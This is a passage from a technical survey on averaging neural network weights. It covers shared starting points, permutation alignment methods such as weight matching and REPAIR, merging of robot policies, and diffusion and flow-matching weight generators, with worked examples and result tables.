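The controller from the worked example shows why this makes averaging safe. Its weight vector is (1, −1, −1, 1), with the incoming weights first, and its gain is 1. Suppose fine-tuning produces two descendants, (1.1, −1.1, −0.9, 0.9) and (0.9, −0.9, −1.1, 1.1). Each has a gain of 0.99, and their average is the original controller.

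More generally, suppose the loss is roughly quadratic in the region that contains both descendants. Let d = θ_A − θ_B, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The loss at the midpoint is then

L(θ̄) = ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)] − ⅛dᵀHd.

If the loss curves upwards along the line, the last term makes the loss at the midpoint lower than the average of the two models' losses. Networks whose units are in different orders are too far apart for this approximation, and the loss can rise and then fall along the line between them.

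People who fine-tune a pretrained model several times normally keep the version that scores best on held-out data. *Model soups* (2022) reports that averaging the weights of several versions often gives a better model than any one of them, and the average takes no more compute to run than a single version. Good models also seem to be common near pretrained weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) found that for some tasks, most random changes to a pretrained model's weights raised its accuracy.

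There are exceptions, especially among language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a language model from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the copies with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also made a larger language model less stable when they fine-tuned it on maths problems. The distance between two fine-tuned models does not reliably predict the barrier between them either. Larger distances went with larger barriers in the image classifiers, but the two had little or no relation in the language models.

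Recent work in reinforcement learning also relies on networks having a common starting point. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights to write programs. The runs they compared started from the same checkpoint but used different rewards. The loosest reward required a program to pass only tests with short inputs. The strictest required it to pass every test, including some with inputs so long that slow programs run out of time.

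They then moved along the straight line from a model trained with a loose reward to one trained with a strict reward. The share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat, while the failures shifted smoothly from programs that were too slow to programs that were wrong. In one of the 32-billion-weight settings, the share stayed nearly flat even for λ between −0.5 and 1.5, a range that extends beyond both trained models. Yet for 47% of the hard problems, some models along this line found a solution and others did not. Descendants can therefore behave differently and still have a useful average, which is encouraging for a generator that has to produce policies between the ones it has stored. Zheng and colleagues did not compare models from separate starts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this smoothness comes from the shared checkpoint.

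Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Physical RSI*, repeatedly average weights to improve a robot policy. In each round, they refine the current policy on tasks where it fails, with a penalty for moving too far from its old behaviour. They then compute several weighted averages of the old and refined weights, test each on 42 simulated tasks and keep the best. They argue that the two policies can be averaged because they share a common ancestor. The final policy succeeded in 20.7% of attempts, against 14.9% for the next best entry on the benchmark. However, they did not run the procedure without averaging, so the contribution of averaging is unknown. Because they kept only the best candidate in each round, the final score also would not reveal any averages that failed.

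### Training data for weight generators

A weight generator may need thousands of networks as training data, and its builders can often choose how to produce them. The easiest way to get networks that share an arrangement is to save many checkpoints from a single training run. p-diff, which generates image classifiers, learned from such checkpoints, though its outputs may be little more than interpolations between them.

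Another option is to start every network from the same weights and train each one separately. This gives more variety, but Frankle and colleagues' results suggest starting from a partly trained network unless a test shows that random weights are good enough. The same barrier test can be used to choose k, by splitting a few pairs at different points in training and taking the earliest split that leaves no barrier.

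A third approach is to generate the training set with other hypernetworks. *NNiT* (Kim, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) did this for a generator of robot-arm policies. The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. It divides each weight matrix into small square patches, much as image generators do with pictures. This requires neighbouring weights to be related, but ordinary training doesn't arrange hidden units that way.

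Kim and colleagues first trained a single expert policy. They then trained 128 graph hypernetworks, which generate a network's weights from a description of its layers, to produce policies that imitate the expert. They collected policies in 64 shapes, each with four hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. For each shape they kept 100 policies that succeeded often enough, 6,400 in total.

The 128 hypernetworks had different random seeds, so these policies have no common ancestor. The sizes of their corresponding weights still had a correlation of about 0.65 across seeds, compared with about 0 for policies trained in the ordinary way. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the hypernetworks' design, in which a convolutional network produces neighbouring weights from shared features.

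They also tested whether the generator depends on this structure by randomly reordering the hidden units of every policy in the training set, which did not change how any policy behaved. When they trained the generator on the reordered policies, its success rate at picking up a cube fell from 78.8% to 0% for network shapes it had not seen in training.

Shuffling breaks the correspondence between policies, but it also scatters neighbouring weights that the patches rely on, so the result does not show that averaging caused the failure. Applying one fixed shuffle to all policies of the same shape would distinguish the two effects, because it would scatter the neighbouring weights but keep the correspondence.

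The correlation of 0.65 also does not mean that these policies can be averaged, because it ignores the signs of the weights. In a comparison of 35 policies generated from different seeds, the cosine similarity between each policy and its nearest other policy averaged only 0.07, which means they were almost at right angles, like unrelated policies. A diffusion model can learn from patterns in the sizes of weights, but a generator trained with squared error would still average the signed values.

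### What a shared start costs

Networks with a common ancestor tend to be less varied. Kwok and colleagues noted this for fine-tuned models and found that disturbing a copy early in training can restore some variety. When they combined the outputs of an original ResNet and its disturbed copy, accuracy was higher when the two networks' representations differed more, but fine-tuned vision transformers did not show this pattern. Disturbing the copy also makes the weights harder to average, so one has to choose between networks that average well and networks that complement each other.

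For policies, the loss may be larger. If each training run specialises in one family of behaviours, as Rahn and colleagues suggest, a generator trained on a single run may get no examples of the others. This matters little if the goal is just to reach a given return, but much more if the generator should produce several ways of doing a task or if the ancestor has converged on a poor strategy.

Kim and colleagues report that their method does not reduce variety. The internal representations of their generated policies were less similar to one another than those of policies trained separately in the ordinary way. But all the generated policies imitate one expert, and differences in representation do not show that they solve the task differently.

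A shared start also has to be planned before training. Someone who downloads networks from a public repository can't give them one afterwards, though some may already have been fine-tuned from the same published model. This possibility is worth checking when a paper reports that separately trained networks average well. Tian and colleagues warn that the literature often confuses copies of one model with independently trained models. One of their examples is a 2018 result on large photographs, in which both classifiers were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network.

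### The scale of a generator's first outputs

When a generator produces its own training data, as UDRLPG and GoGePo do, its untrained outputs are the common starting point. If these outputs favour one arrangement, as Di Ventura and colleagues suggest, the arrangement's order is hard to control directly, but its scale is easy to set.

Faccio and colleagues found that GoGePo's untrained hypernetwork produced weights much larger than those of a normally initialised policy, and of roughly the same size in every layer. Normal initialisation uses smaller weights in layers that receive more inputs. They therefore multiplied the generator's output for each layer by

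2/√n,

where n is the number of units in the previous layer. For n = 256, the factor is 1/8.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the raw weights are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, which the factor scales to the usual range of −0.0625 to 0.0625. If a tanh unit receives 256 independent inputs of size 1, its sum typically has a size of about 4.6 with the raw weights and 0.58 with the scaled ones. At 4.6, tanh is almost flat, so the unit outputs nearly 1 and hardly reacts to small changes in its inputs or weights. At 0.58, it outputs about 0.52 and still responds to them.

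Faccio and colleagues tested the scaling on Swimmer and Hopper, with five runs per setting. They also tested turning off weighted sampling, the method they use to train more often on recent policies. Output scaling was very important on Swimmer, while most of the improvement on Hopper came from weighted sampling. They call the scaling factor a heuristic and suspect that untrained generators can still produce policies that are hard to improve by adding noise. This may explain the difficulties they had on a double-pendulum task.

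GoGePo does not learn by copying stored weights, so this experiment shows that scale affects learning but provides no evidence about averaging. Scaling also does not determine the order of the hidden units, so two generators with the same scaling factor could still use different units for the same function.

### Architectures without interchangeable units

Another approach is to change the architecture so that hidden units can't trade places. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways of doing this.

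The first fixes some of each unit's incoming weights at random values that training never changes. The fixed weights are in different positions for different units, and every network uses the same positions and values. If two units traded places, their fixed weights would have to move too, which the architecture doesn't allow. A layer's weight matrix is then

W′ = M ⊙ W + (1 − M) ⊙ F,

where W holds the trainable weights, F holds the fixed values, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. M has a 1 wherever a weight is trainable and a 0 wherever it is fixed.

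The second method changes the activation function. Normally, φ acts on each unit's sum separately. Lim and colleagues multiply each unit's sum by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a fixed random mixture of all the sums in the layer. Each unit has its own mixture, so reordering the units changes the result.

They trained at least five pairs of networks for each setting and measured the barrier in test loss at the midpoint. For comparison, they aligned pairs of standard networks with Git Re-Basin, a method that reorders one network's units to match another's.

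| Network | Standard | Standard, aligned | New activation | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.19 | about 0 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, small photographs | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| The same ResNet, 8 times wider | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, citation data | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Assigning equal probability to the ten kinds of photograph gives a loss of 2.3, so the averages of the standard ResNets are worse than guessing. Fixing weights almost removes the barrier in three of the four cases without any alignment. In the narrower ResNet, a substantial barrier remains, and its size varies a lot between pairs.

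Apart from any effect on symmetry, fixed weights may help by acting as a shared start that training cannot remove. Lim and colleagues found that the fixed weights had to be much larger than the trainable ones, for example with a standard deviation of 1 instead of about 1/√1000. With inputs of similar size, one such fixed weight contributes as much to the variation in a unit's sum as 1,000 trainable weights. All the networks therefore share a large part of what each unit computes. Lim and colleagues also leave open whether some other property of these networks explains the result.

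Fixing some of a network's weights also helps other networks that take those weights as input. Lim and colleagues trained a simple network to predict a classifier's test accuracy from its weights, given as one long list. Its predictions explained 33% of the variation in accuracy among standard classifiers and 59% among classifiers with some weights fixed. This suggests that a plain generator, which outputs such a list, might also learn these classifiers more easily, but Lim and colleagues did not test generators or policies.

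Asymmetric networks can take longer to train, especially if they differ a lot from standard ones. The approach also doesn't work for existing networks, because all the networks must use the same fixed values from the start.

Removing symmetries does not stop different behaviours from being averaged. In the worked example, one could fix the incoming weights at 1 and −1 and train only the outgoing weights. Swapped and rescaled copies would then be impossible, and averaging two policies would average their gains exactly. But averaging the policies with gains of 0.4 and 2 would still produce a policy whose return is higher than the command.

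## Aligning networks before averaging them

Networks trained from different starting weights can still be aligned after training, even if they were downloaded, as long as their layers have the same sizes. Alignment reorders the hidden units of one network to match those of the other, without changing what either network does. It helps only if the two networks have learned similar hidden units.

### The permutation conjecture

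In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that the hidden units of most networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of those networks. SGD is the standard training method, and it computes each gradient on a small random batch of data. The formal version of the conjecture requires a network wider than some unspecified minimum and allows a few exceptions, so a barrier between two narrow networks would not refute it.

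Nobody can try every order, so Entezari and colleagues tested the conjecture indirectly. They measured barriers between networks from separate training runs and between randomly reordered copies of a single trained network. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers were about the same size, as expected if separate runs differ mainly in the order of their units. This supports the conjecture less strongly for deep networks, because their barriers were close to the maximum in both cases, and networks with nothing in common would also produce barriers that large.

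They also proved the conjecture for very wide ReLU networks with a single hidden layer and random, untrained weights. They did not account for rescaling because, they argued, SGD tends to balance a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so separate runs should end at similar scales.

Reordering can matter even when the path between two networks is allowed to curve. Zhao and colleagues studied networks with invertible weight matrices and no activation functions. The perfect solutions of such a network form separate pieces with no path between them, and reordering the hidden units can move a solution from one piece to another.

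The conjecture can't hold for every good weight vector. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) constructed two good solutions that no reordering of neurons connects, so the property must come from how SGD chooses among solutions. They also found that the property is absent early in training and appears only later. They note that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for a wide network, because a failed search may have missed the right order.

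### Matching hidden units by their weights

Ainsworth and colleagues' fastest method, weight matching, searches for the order of network B's units that brings its weight vector closest to network A's. Reordering the units does not change the vector's length, so the closest order is the one that gives the two vectors the largest dot product.

Take two ReLU networks with two inputs, three hidden units, one output and no biases:

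| Hidden unit | A: incoming | A: outgoing | B: incoming | B: outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 0.8, 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | −1 | 1.2, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 1.2 | −1 |

The score of a pair is the dot product of the two units' weights. For unit 1 of A and unit 2 of B, it is 1 × 1.2 + 0 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 5.2. The nine scores are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.4 | 5.2 | −2.0 |
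| A2 | 0.2 | −2.0 | 2.2 |
| A3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

A1 and A3 both score highest with B2, but B2 can have only one partner. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score is called a linear assignment problem. There are six possible pairings here, and the best matches A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, for a total of 10. The existing order scores 0.6. For large layers, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possibility.

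Reordering B this way reduces the distance between the networks from 4.4 to 0.4. For the input (1, 0), A outputs 3 and B outputs 3.04. Averaging their weights directly produces a network that outputs 1.56, while averaging them after alignment produces one that outputs 3.01.

With two or more hidden layers, the problem is much harder. The weights between two hidden layers depend on the order of both, so the best order for each layer depends on the order of the other. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. They settle for a good combination, and find it one layer at a time:

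1. Start with B's units in their existing order.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. For each layer, hold the other layers fixed, score every pair of units and solve the assignment problem.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

If Aₗ and Bₗ are the two networks' weight matrices leading into layer l, and Pₗ is the current reordering of that layer, the table of scores is

Sₗ = AₗPₗ₋₁Bₗᵀ + Aₗ₊₁ᵀPₗ₊₁Bₗ₊₁.

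The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights. If the units have biases, the product of the two biases is added to the score. No step can lower the total score, and the units can be ordered in only finitely many ways, so the procedure must stop. It may not stop at the best combination of orders. It usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes and needs no data.

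Weight matching only reorders units, but units in tanh policies, such as those used by Faccio and colleagues, can also differ in sign. Flipping the signs of a unit's weights reverses the sign of its score, so one can solve the assignment problem using the absolute values of the scores, then flip every unit of B whose chosen score was negative.

### Putting the units on the same scale

In ReLU networks, differences in scale can cause weight matching to pair the wrong neurons. Suppose we divide the incoming weights of B1 in the example by 5 and multiply its outgoing weight by 5. Network B still computes the same function, but the score of A1 with B1 rises from 2.4 to 8.2. The matching with the best total now pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B2, which is wrong.

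Normalising each unit before matching, as in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, prevents this. B1's incoming weights then have length 1 whatever factor we applied to B1, and matching finds the right pairs again. In a deeper network, the program should work from the first hidden layer to the last, because one layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights.

In the worked example, averaging the original controller with the copy that was both swapped and rescaled by 4 gave a return of −39,700. Matching the two before averaging undoes the swap and raises the return to −1.15. Normalising them as well raises it to −1.04, the same as the original's.

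A penalty on large weights has a similar effect during training. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights w by α and dividing its outgoing weights a by α changes its contribution to the penalty to α²‖w‖² + ‖a‖²/α². This is smallest when the rescaled incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length, so the penalty fixes the unit's scale. Wang and colleagues argue that once the weights of a ReLU network are as small as they can be without changing its function, reordering units is essentially the only symmetry left in typical cases. Networks trained for long enough with such a penalty may therefore need no separate normalisation.

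### Matching by activations, and learning the order

Activation matching compares units by their outputs instead of their weights. It runs both networks on the same inputs, records each hidden unit's outputs and pairs the units whose outputs agree most closely. Each layer is then a separate assignment problem with an exact solution, so there is no need to iterate between layers. However, the method needs data, which for policies would be observations. It seems sensible to collect these from both policies' episodes, since some units may respond only in situations that one of the policies never reaches.

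A more direct method searches for the order of B's units that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. Gradient descent can't do this on its own, because an order can't change by a small amount. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore keep an adjustable copy of B's weights. At each step, the program finds the reordering of B that is closest to this copy, averages it with A and computes the gradient of the loss. It then applies the gradient to the copy, as if the copy itself had been averaged with A. A later method by Peña and colleagues uses soft permutations, in which a unit may be matched 70% to one partner and 30% to another, and rounds them to a real order at the end.

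In Ainsworth and colleagues' tests, the learned orders gave the lowest barriers but took by far the most computing time. Weight matching and activation matching performed about equally well, and not much worse than the learned orders. On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, alignment reduced it by 67%.

### Narrow networks

Alignment works much better on wide networks. Ainsworth and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks of several widths on small photographs. At normal width, a barrier remained after alignment, but it shrank as the networks got wider and disappeared for the widest ResNets.

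This limit remained in 2026. Kiss and colleagues report that barriers between ResNet-20 networks stay large after weight matching at both normal and double width. They describe the original success as limited to networks 16 to 32 times wider than normal. Either the matching methods fail to find good orderings of the units in narrow networks, or separate runs of a narrow network learn units that have no counterparts. A layer with few units can represent only some features, and these may differ between runs.

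Making a small network slightly wider may not lower the barrier. Entezari and colleagues found that, without alignment, barriers grow with width and then shrink, peaking at about the size where the network can just fit its training data. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu find a related pattern in theory for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Even with the best reordering, the barrier falls, rises and falls again as width increases, following a double-descent curve.

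Kiss and colleagues' main finding is that a small step from one aligned network towards another can improve accuracy. At 16 times the normal width, moving a tenth of the way raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Without alignment, the same step lowered it by 0.07 points, and a step towards a random point made almost no difference. Setting 95% of the weights to zero cut accuracy from about 94.5% to 74.6%, but increased the gain from the step to about 1.5 points. The gains were negligible at normal and double width, where networks in the middle of the line between the two also perform poorly.

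### Variance collapse

Even well-matched units are not identical, and averaging them weakens their response. In the first hidden layer, every unit of the averaged network receives the same inputs as its two originals, so its sum is exactly the mean of theirs. If the two sums have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ½(1 + ρ)·Var(X₁).

Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that matched units typically have a correlation of about 0.4, so the averaged unit has only 70% of the original variance. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the loss, which they call variance collapse, appears to build up with depth. In an averaged network with 35 layers, the last units barely reacted to the input, so the network could no longer tell one image from another.

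Averaging more networks removes more of the variance. For n networks whose matched units all have correlation ρ with one another, the share of variance that remains is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With ρ = 0.4, that is 70% for two networks, 46% for ten and close to 40% for very many. A generator that fits the mean of many aligned policies would lose variance in the same way, but control policies often have only two hidden layers, so the loss would build up over fewer layers.

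The correction, also called REPAIR, rescales and shifts each unit's sum so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages from the original networks. With a correlation of 0.4, the scaling factor in the first layer is 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. A quick version computes the factors from the original networks alone. The exact version also runs about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network to measure its units. The program can then build the factors and shifts into the weights and biases, so the network stays the same size.

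The quick version was enough for fully connected networks on handwritten digits. Averages of aligned networks kept an accuracy above 90% up to 27 layers with the correction, but only up to 6 without it. For image classifiers, Jordan and colleagues report these accuracies at the midpoint:

| Aligned networks | Average | Average with REPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 66.0% | 94.1% |
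| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, batch normalisation | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, layer normalisation | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet-18 networks for small photographs had an accuracy of 95.5%, so the correction recovers almost all of the lost accuracy. On ImageNet, the corrected average of two ResNet-50 networks is still about 20 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

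Layer normalisation recalculates the units' spread for every input and so partly repairs the collapse by itself, while batch normalisation uses stored values and does not. This explains why Singh and Jaggi found a barrier of 16 percentage points between ResNets even with a strong alignment method, while Ainsworth and colleagues, who had replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, found none.

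A corrected average no longer lies on the straight line between the two networks, so Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that their results only partly support the permutation conjecture. The correction is also harder to apply to a policy generator, which outputs a mean without retaining the policies behind it. One could record how much each unit typically varies in the aligned training policies and rescale the generated policy to match.

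Aligned networks don't need to have learned exactly the same task. Ainsworth and colleagues divided photographs from 100 categories between two networks, so that each trained mostly on half of the categories. The best average of their aligned weights had a lower loss across all 100 categories than either original network, but not a higher accuracy. When Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with batch normalisation and REPAIR, the best loss fell from 1.73 to 1.30, partly because the original networks were better.

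### Why matching works although the weights stay far apart

The obvious explanation for these results is that matching brings the two weight vectors close together. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, show that it hardly does:

| Network | Reduction in distance | Barrier after matching | Barrier predicted from local curvature |
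|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, small photographs | 6.6% | 0.04 | 2.96 |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | 7.0% | 0.17 | 7.52 |
| Fully connected, clothing | 17.9% | −0.18 | 0.93 |
| Fully connected, digits | 20.3% | −0.03 | 0.04 |

If the two weight vectors start at right angles and have equal lengths, reducing the distance between them by 7% raises their cosine similarity to only about 0.13. The prediction in the last column uses the kind of quadratic approximation that explains why models fine-tuned from the same one average well. Except on handwritten digits, that prediction is far too pessimistic here, so closeness can't explain why averaging works after alignment.

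Ito and colleagues found a better explanation by using singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix into simple parts. Each part detects one pattern in the layer's input, multiplies it by a strength and produces one pattern in the output. Ten networks from separate training runs had almost the same strengths in their hidden layers, but different patterns. Reordering the units changes the patterns but not the strengths.

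Weight matching maximises a dot product that depends most on the strongest parts of the weights, so it aligns those parts first. They also determine most of a hidden layer's output, because the layer's inputs lie mostly along the strongest patterns. The many weak parts remain unaligned and account for much of the remaining distance between the networks, but they have little effect on the output. Activation matching produced much the same alignment.

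This is consistent with evidence that separately trained networks remain quite different after alignment. Piven and colleagues took digit classifiers from a collection of 10,000, aligned others in the collection to each one, and looked for its nearest neighbour. The average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.56. For classifiers of small photographs, it was 0.61. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.56 are 0.94 times their length apart, compared with 1.41 times for vectors at right angles. Even if every pair in a large set were that similar, the mean of the set would be only about 75% as long as its members. Aligned networks are therefore far from being noisy copies of one network, the case in which averaging is clearly safe.

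### Aligning more than two networks

Averaging many networks requires an order for each network's neurons that works for all the networks at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that most of the evidence shows only that any two networks can be connected by reordering, possibly with a different order for each partner. But the paper also finds that barriers among three networks shrink as width increases, which suggests that a common order may exist for wide networks.

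The choice of method matters more when aligning several networks than when aligning a pair. Ito and colleagues aligned networks B and C to a network A, but not to each other. After weight matching, the strong patterns of B and C were also partly aligned, and the barrier between them was smaller than with learned orders. Learned orders had connected each pair well without aligning the patterns or reducing the distance. They seem to find a low-loss route that happens to exist between two particular networks, so connecting B to A this way does little to connect B to C.

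For a generator, weight matching to a common reference is a better starting point than learning a unit order for each pair of policies. The program would pick one stored policy as the reference, align all the others to it and train the generator on the result. Training with squared error would then fit a mean of matched units. The mean of the whole group would still need testing.

### Very wide networks without alignment

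Some networks are so wide that they don't need alignment. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged separately trained classifiers in their original order. The barriers, in percentage points of accuracy at the midpoint, were small:

| Network | Times normal width | No alignment | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 16 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
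| Fully connected, clothing | 16 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, small photographs | 16 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | 32 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results varied too much between merges for the table to prove that matching does harm. Shuffling the units at random before averaging did not ruin the result, so their order no longer mattered much.

Their explanation is that a very wide network uses only a small share of its units strongly. In two separate runs, these are mostly different units, so the average contains both networks side by side, with little interference. Each weight is halved, however, because its counterpart in the other network is close to irrelevant. For a ReLU network without biases, the output therefore shrinks by half at every layer of weights. With L such layers,

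f(x; θ̄) ≈ (½)ᴸ(f_A(x) + f_B(x)),

which is the mean output of the two networks multiplied by (½)ᴸ⁻¹.

A classifier picks the category with the largest output, so shrinking all outputs equally does not change its answer. It does make the classifier less confident, and Ito and colleagues had to rescale the outputs to bring the loss barrier close to zero. The problem would be more serious for a policy that outputs a force or a speed, because shrinking its output changes the action. With two hidden layers, L is 3, so if two policies both output 0.8, their average would output about 0.2. Averaging ten such policies would divide the action by 100.

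The effect also depends on strong weight decay, which leaves most units almost unused. When Ito and colleagues reduced the weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers again. A policy trained without weight decay may well not show the effect, however wide it is.

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, ask more generally when separate runs give the same job to the same unit. In designs such as Lim and colleagues' networks with fixed weights, units can't be swapped exactly, but two units may still be able to do each other's jobs on the inputs that occur. For example, a unit that doesn't receive one pixel may be able to estimate that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels. However, the same job may require much larger weights in one unit than in another. Training tends to favour small weights, so if these differences are large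 enough, every run should give each job to the same unit. That may be why fixing a few weights works in some networks and not in others.

### Transformers and mixtures of experts

Reordering alone is not enough to align transformers. Suitable invertible matrices can transform an attention head's queries and keys without changing its output, so two equivalent heads can have weights that no reordering would match. Kiss and colleagues credit Theus and colleagues (2025) with first demonstrating linear mode connectivity for transformers, using a wider class of symmetries that includes reordering as a special case.

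A head's attention scores depend on its query and key matrices, Q and K, only through the product QᵀK, which the invertible matrices leave unchanged. Comparing these products therefore shows which heads correspond, even when their weights look different. Q and K themselves still have to be put into the same form before averaging, because multiplying the averaged matrices does not give the average of the products.

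*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* examines networks in which a gate sets how much each expert contributes. Reordering the experts doesn't change such a network's output as long as the gate's outputs are reordered in the same way, so an alignment method has to match the experts as well as the hidden units inside them. With four experts per layer, it could match the hidden units for all 16 pairs of experts across the two networks, take the best score for each pair, and then solve one more assignment problem to match the experts. The score should also take the gate's weights into account, since two experts that do similar things may be used for different inputs.

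### Merging robot policies

The most thorough test of alignment on policies is FLEET-MERGE, a method by Wang and colleagues for combining policies that different robots have learned from their own demonstrations. It sends weights between robots instead of recordings, and it aligns all the policies to a common reference:

1. Average all the policies in their current order to get the reference.
2. Select some of the policies. For each, adjust a soft permutation by gradient descent so that random mixtures of the policy and the reference imitate that robot's demonstrations better.
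3. Round each soft permutation to a real order, and repeat from step 1.

The policies are recurrent, so their hidden units also receive the layer's own values from the previous time step. If a unit changes position, both its row and its column must move in the matrix of weights applied to those values.

Wang and colleagues report that FLEET-MERGE outperformed the alternatives by more than 50%. When finished policies were merged just once, it did better than plain averaging and Git Re-Basin on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, including when the robots' data came from different mixes of tasks. For some tasks, almost no barrier remained between aligned policies trained on the same data. Merged policies were also a better starting point for further training on a small new dataset.

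Their most striking result, one policy that handles all 50 tasks, is weaker evidence for alignment. The program merged the policies repeatedly during training, and every robot continued from the merged policy each time. After the first merge, the policies therefore shared a starting point, which makes averaging easier even without alignment. All the policies also learned by imitation. Policies that learn from rewards, each from its own experience, may differ more in behaviour, and reordering can't remove that difference.

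The experiments also show that the best kind of alignment depends on the architecture. For linear controllers with a memory, aligning over all invertible transformations of the memory, which leave the actions unchanged, worked better than reordering alone. But for nonlinear networks, skipping the rounding step left units partly matched to several partners and made the merged networks clearly worse, because such a mixture changes what the network computes.

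## Generators that model a distribution over weights

A generator trained by squared error on weights outputs only one network per command, the mean of the networks stored for that command, however well they are aligned. Diffusion and flow matching models instead learn a distribution over weight vectors and sample one network at a time, starting from random noise, so the same command can produce different networks. In principle this makes alignment unnecessary, but several of these generators fail to produce useful networks when their training networks are arranged differently.

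### Learning a direction at every noisy point

Flow matching is the easier of the two to describe. In the version that Piven and colleagues use, a training step works as follows:

1. The program picks a stored weight vector w₁ at random and fills a vector w₀ of the same length with random noise.
2. It picks a time t between 0 and 1 and computes the point w_t = (1 − t)w₀ + tw₁ on the straight line between them.
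3. It trains a network v, which receives w_t and t, to predict the direction of travel w₁ − w₀. The loss is squared error.

To generate a network, the program starts from fresh noise at t = 0 and takes small steps in the directions v predicts until t = 1. A command or task description can be an extra input to v.

Because the loss is squared error, the best prediction is still a mean:

u_t(w) = E[w₁ − w₀ | w_t = w] = (E[w₁ | w_t = w] − w)/(1 − t).

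The direction at each point therefore leads towards a weighted average of the stored networks. A stored network counts for more in this average if the point is more likely to be a mixture of noise and that network. At the start, the noise is independent of the target, so all the stored networks count equally, but later one of them dominates the average.

The two equivalent controllers from the worked example show how this works. Suppose the store holds only A = (1, −1, −1, 1) and its swapped copy B = −A. The average that the direction leads towards is then

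E[w₁ | w_t = w] = A·tanh(t(w·A)/(1 − t)²).

At t = 0 this is four zeros, the policy that never acts. A typical point on the way to A has w·A = 4t, which gives A a share of 62% at t = 0.2, 81% at t = 0.3 and 99.97% at t = 0.5. Noise ends at whichever of A and B it starts closer to, even if only slightly. Only noise equally close to both would end at the useless average, and the chance of drawing such noise is zero.

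Diffusion models similarly learn to predict the noise in a noisy weight vector by minimizing squared error. Knowing the average noise at a point is equivalent to knowing the average clean vector there, so a diffusion model also learns a mean that depends on the point.

### Why mixtures can still come out

If v fitted a finite store of networks perfectly, every path would end at a stored network and the generator would produce only copies. New networks can only come from an imperfect fit, in which v smooths over the differences between nearby points. Smoothing between two networks may give a good third one if they are closely related, but it gives the kind of average that fails if they are arranged differently.

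In principle, there is enough information to tell the arrangements apart. Piven and colleagues trained 10,000 digit classifiers with 26,506 weights each. A rough calculation, which treats the weights as independent random numbers with the same spread as the noise, suggests that a perfect v would settle on one of the 10,000 within about the first 3% of the path. If the store held every possible arrangement of every classifier, v would still settle on one within about the first 10%.

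Such a function is hard to learn because it has to send neighbouring noisy points to thousands of targets that are far apart. If the model of v is too small or was trained on too few examples, v still points toward a mean of several networks when it should point toward just one, and the path can end at an unusable mixture.

Piven and colleagues measured how data and capacity affect generators of small classifiers, which have 1,266 weights and an average accuracy of 89%. One generator was a transformer that cuts the list of weights into chunks and isn't designed to account for reordering. With 10 million parameters and 100 training networks, its outputs were 86% accurate, but nearly all of them were close copies of training networks. With 3,000 training networks, accuracy fell to 14%, little better than guessing among ten classes. It then rose to 72% with 12,000 networks and 82% with 50,000.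 The 3,000 networks may have been too many for the generator to memorise and too few for it to learn what they had in common. With a 2-million-parameter transformer, accuracy never recovered and was 11% with 50,000 networks.

### Adding reordered copies to the data

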